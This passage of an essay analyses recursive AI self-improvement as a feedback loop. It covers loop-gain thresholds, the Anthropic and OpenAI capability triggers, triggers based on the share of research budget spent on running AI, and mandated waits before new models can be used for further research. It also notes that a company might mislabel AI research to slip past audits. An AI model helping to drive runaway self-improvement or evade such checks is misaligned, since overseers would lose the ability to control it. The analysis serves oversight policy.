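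If feedback explains the whole speed-up and the loop has settled, Anthropic's twofold threshold corresponds to a gain of 0.5 and OpenAI's fivefold threshold to 0.8. Anthropic's is therefore close to a sensible early trigger, although the company didn't derive it that way. OpenAI's leaves little room for error, because a gain only a quarter higher than 0.8 would make the loop self-sustaining. If the gain jumped straight to 1.1, the speed-up would pass twofold after one trip around the loop and fivefold after four. With six-month trips, it would reach OpenAI's threshold two years after the gain passed 1.

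A trigger could use the share of the research budget that a company spends on running AI instead of an estimated gain. With a return to research of 2.1, the gain could be as much as 4.2 times that share, so it could reach one when the share was 24 percent. A law could require an inspection at 20 percent. An auditor could check the share from the company's records, though the company might try to label some of its AI research as product testing.

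### Slowing the loop instead

Another conventional rule would make each trip around the loop take longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes limits on recursive self-improvement. As Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, one of them is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model for research on future models. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. The wait won't apply to work on security, alignment and safety, so the company will have to decide which research is exempt.

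For a loop with a gain just above one, the effect of a fixed wait depends on how long each trip around the loop takes. If a trip takes six months, a 14-day wait cuts the growth rate by about 7 percent and a 90-day wait cuts it by a third. If trips shorten to one month, the same waits cut it by a third and by three-quarters. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop most when trips are shortest, and it keeps their length from shrinking towards zero. It doesn't bring the gain below one by itself. Older models can continue the research during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that a wait would stop AI improvement from "accelerating out of control".

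The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is, and argues that the driver has to stop because slowing down doesn't help enough. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would delay the last of them by only 84 days.

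The comparison with a cliff overstates how sharp a gain of one is, unless the company has also dropped slow steps such as human review. Häggström's argument is strongest for a company that can't say how far away the threshold is or how quickly it could stop.

A trigger also needs a rule for what happens next. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has suggested checkpoints where a company whose model reaches a set capability would have to present evidence of safety before going further.

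Better measurement could be one way to lift a pause. If trials like those Cunningham and colleagues propose reduced the possible error from a factor of 2.1 to a factor of 1.3, the trigger could rise from 0.43 to 0.69. Companies that wanted to go further would have a reason to run those trials and let outsiders check the results.
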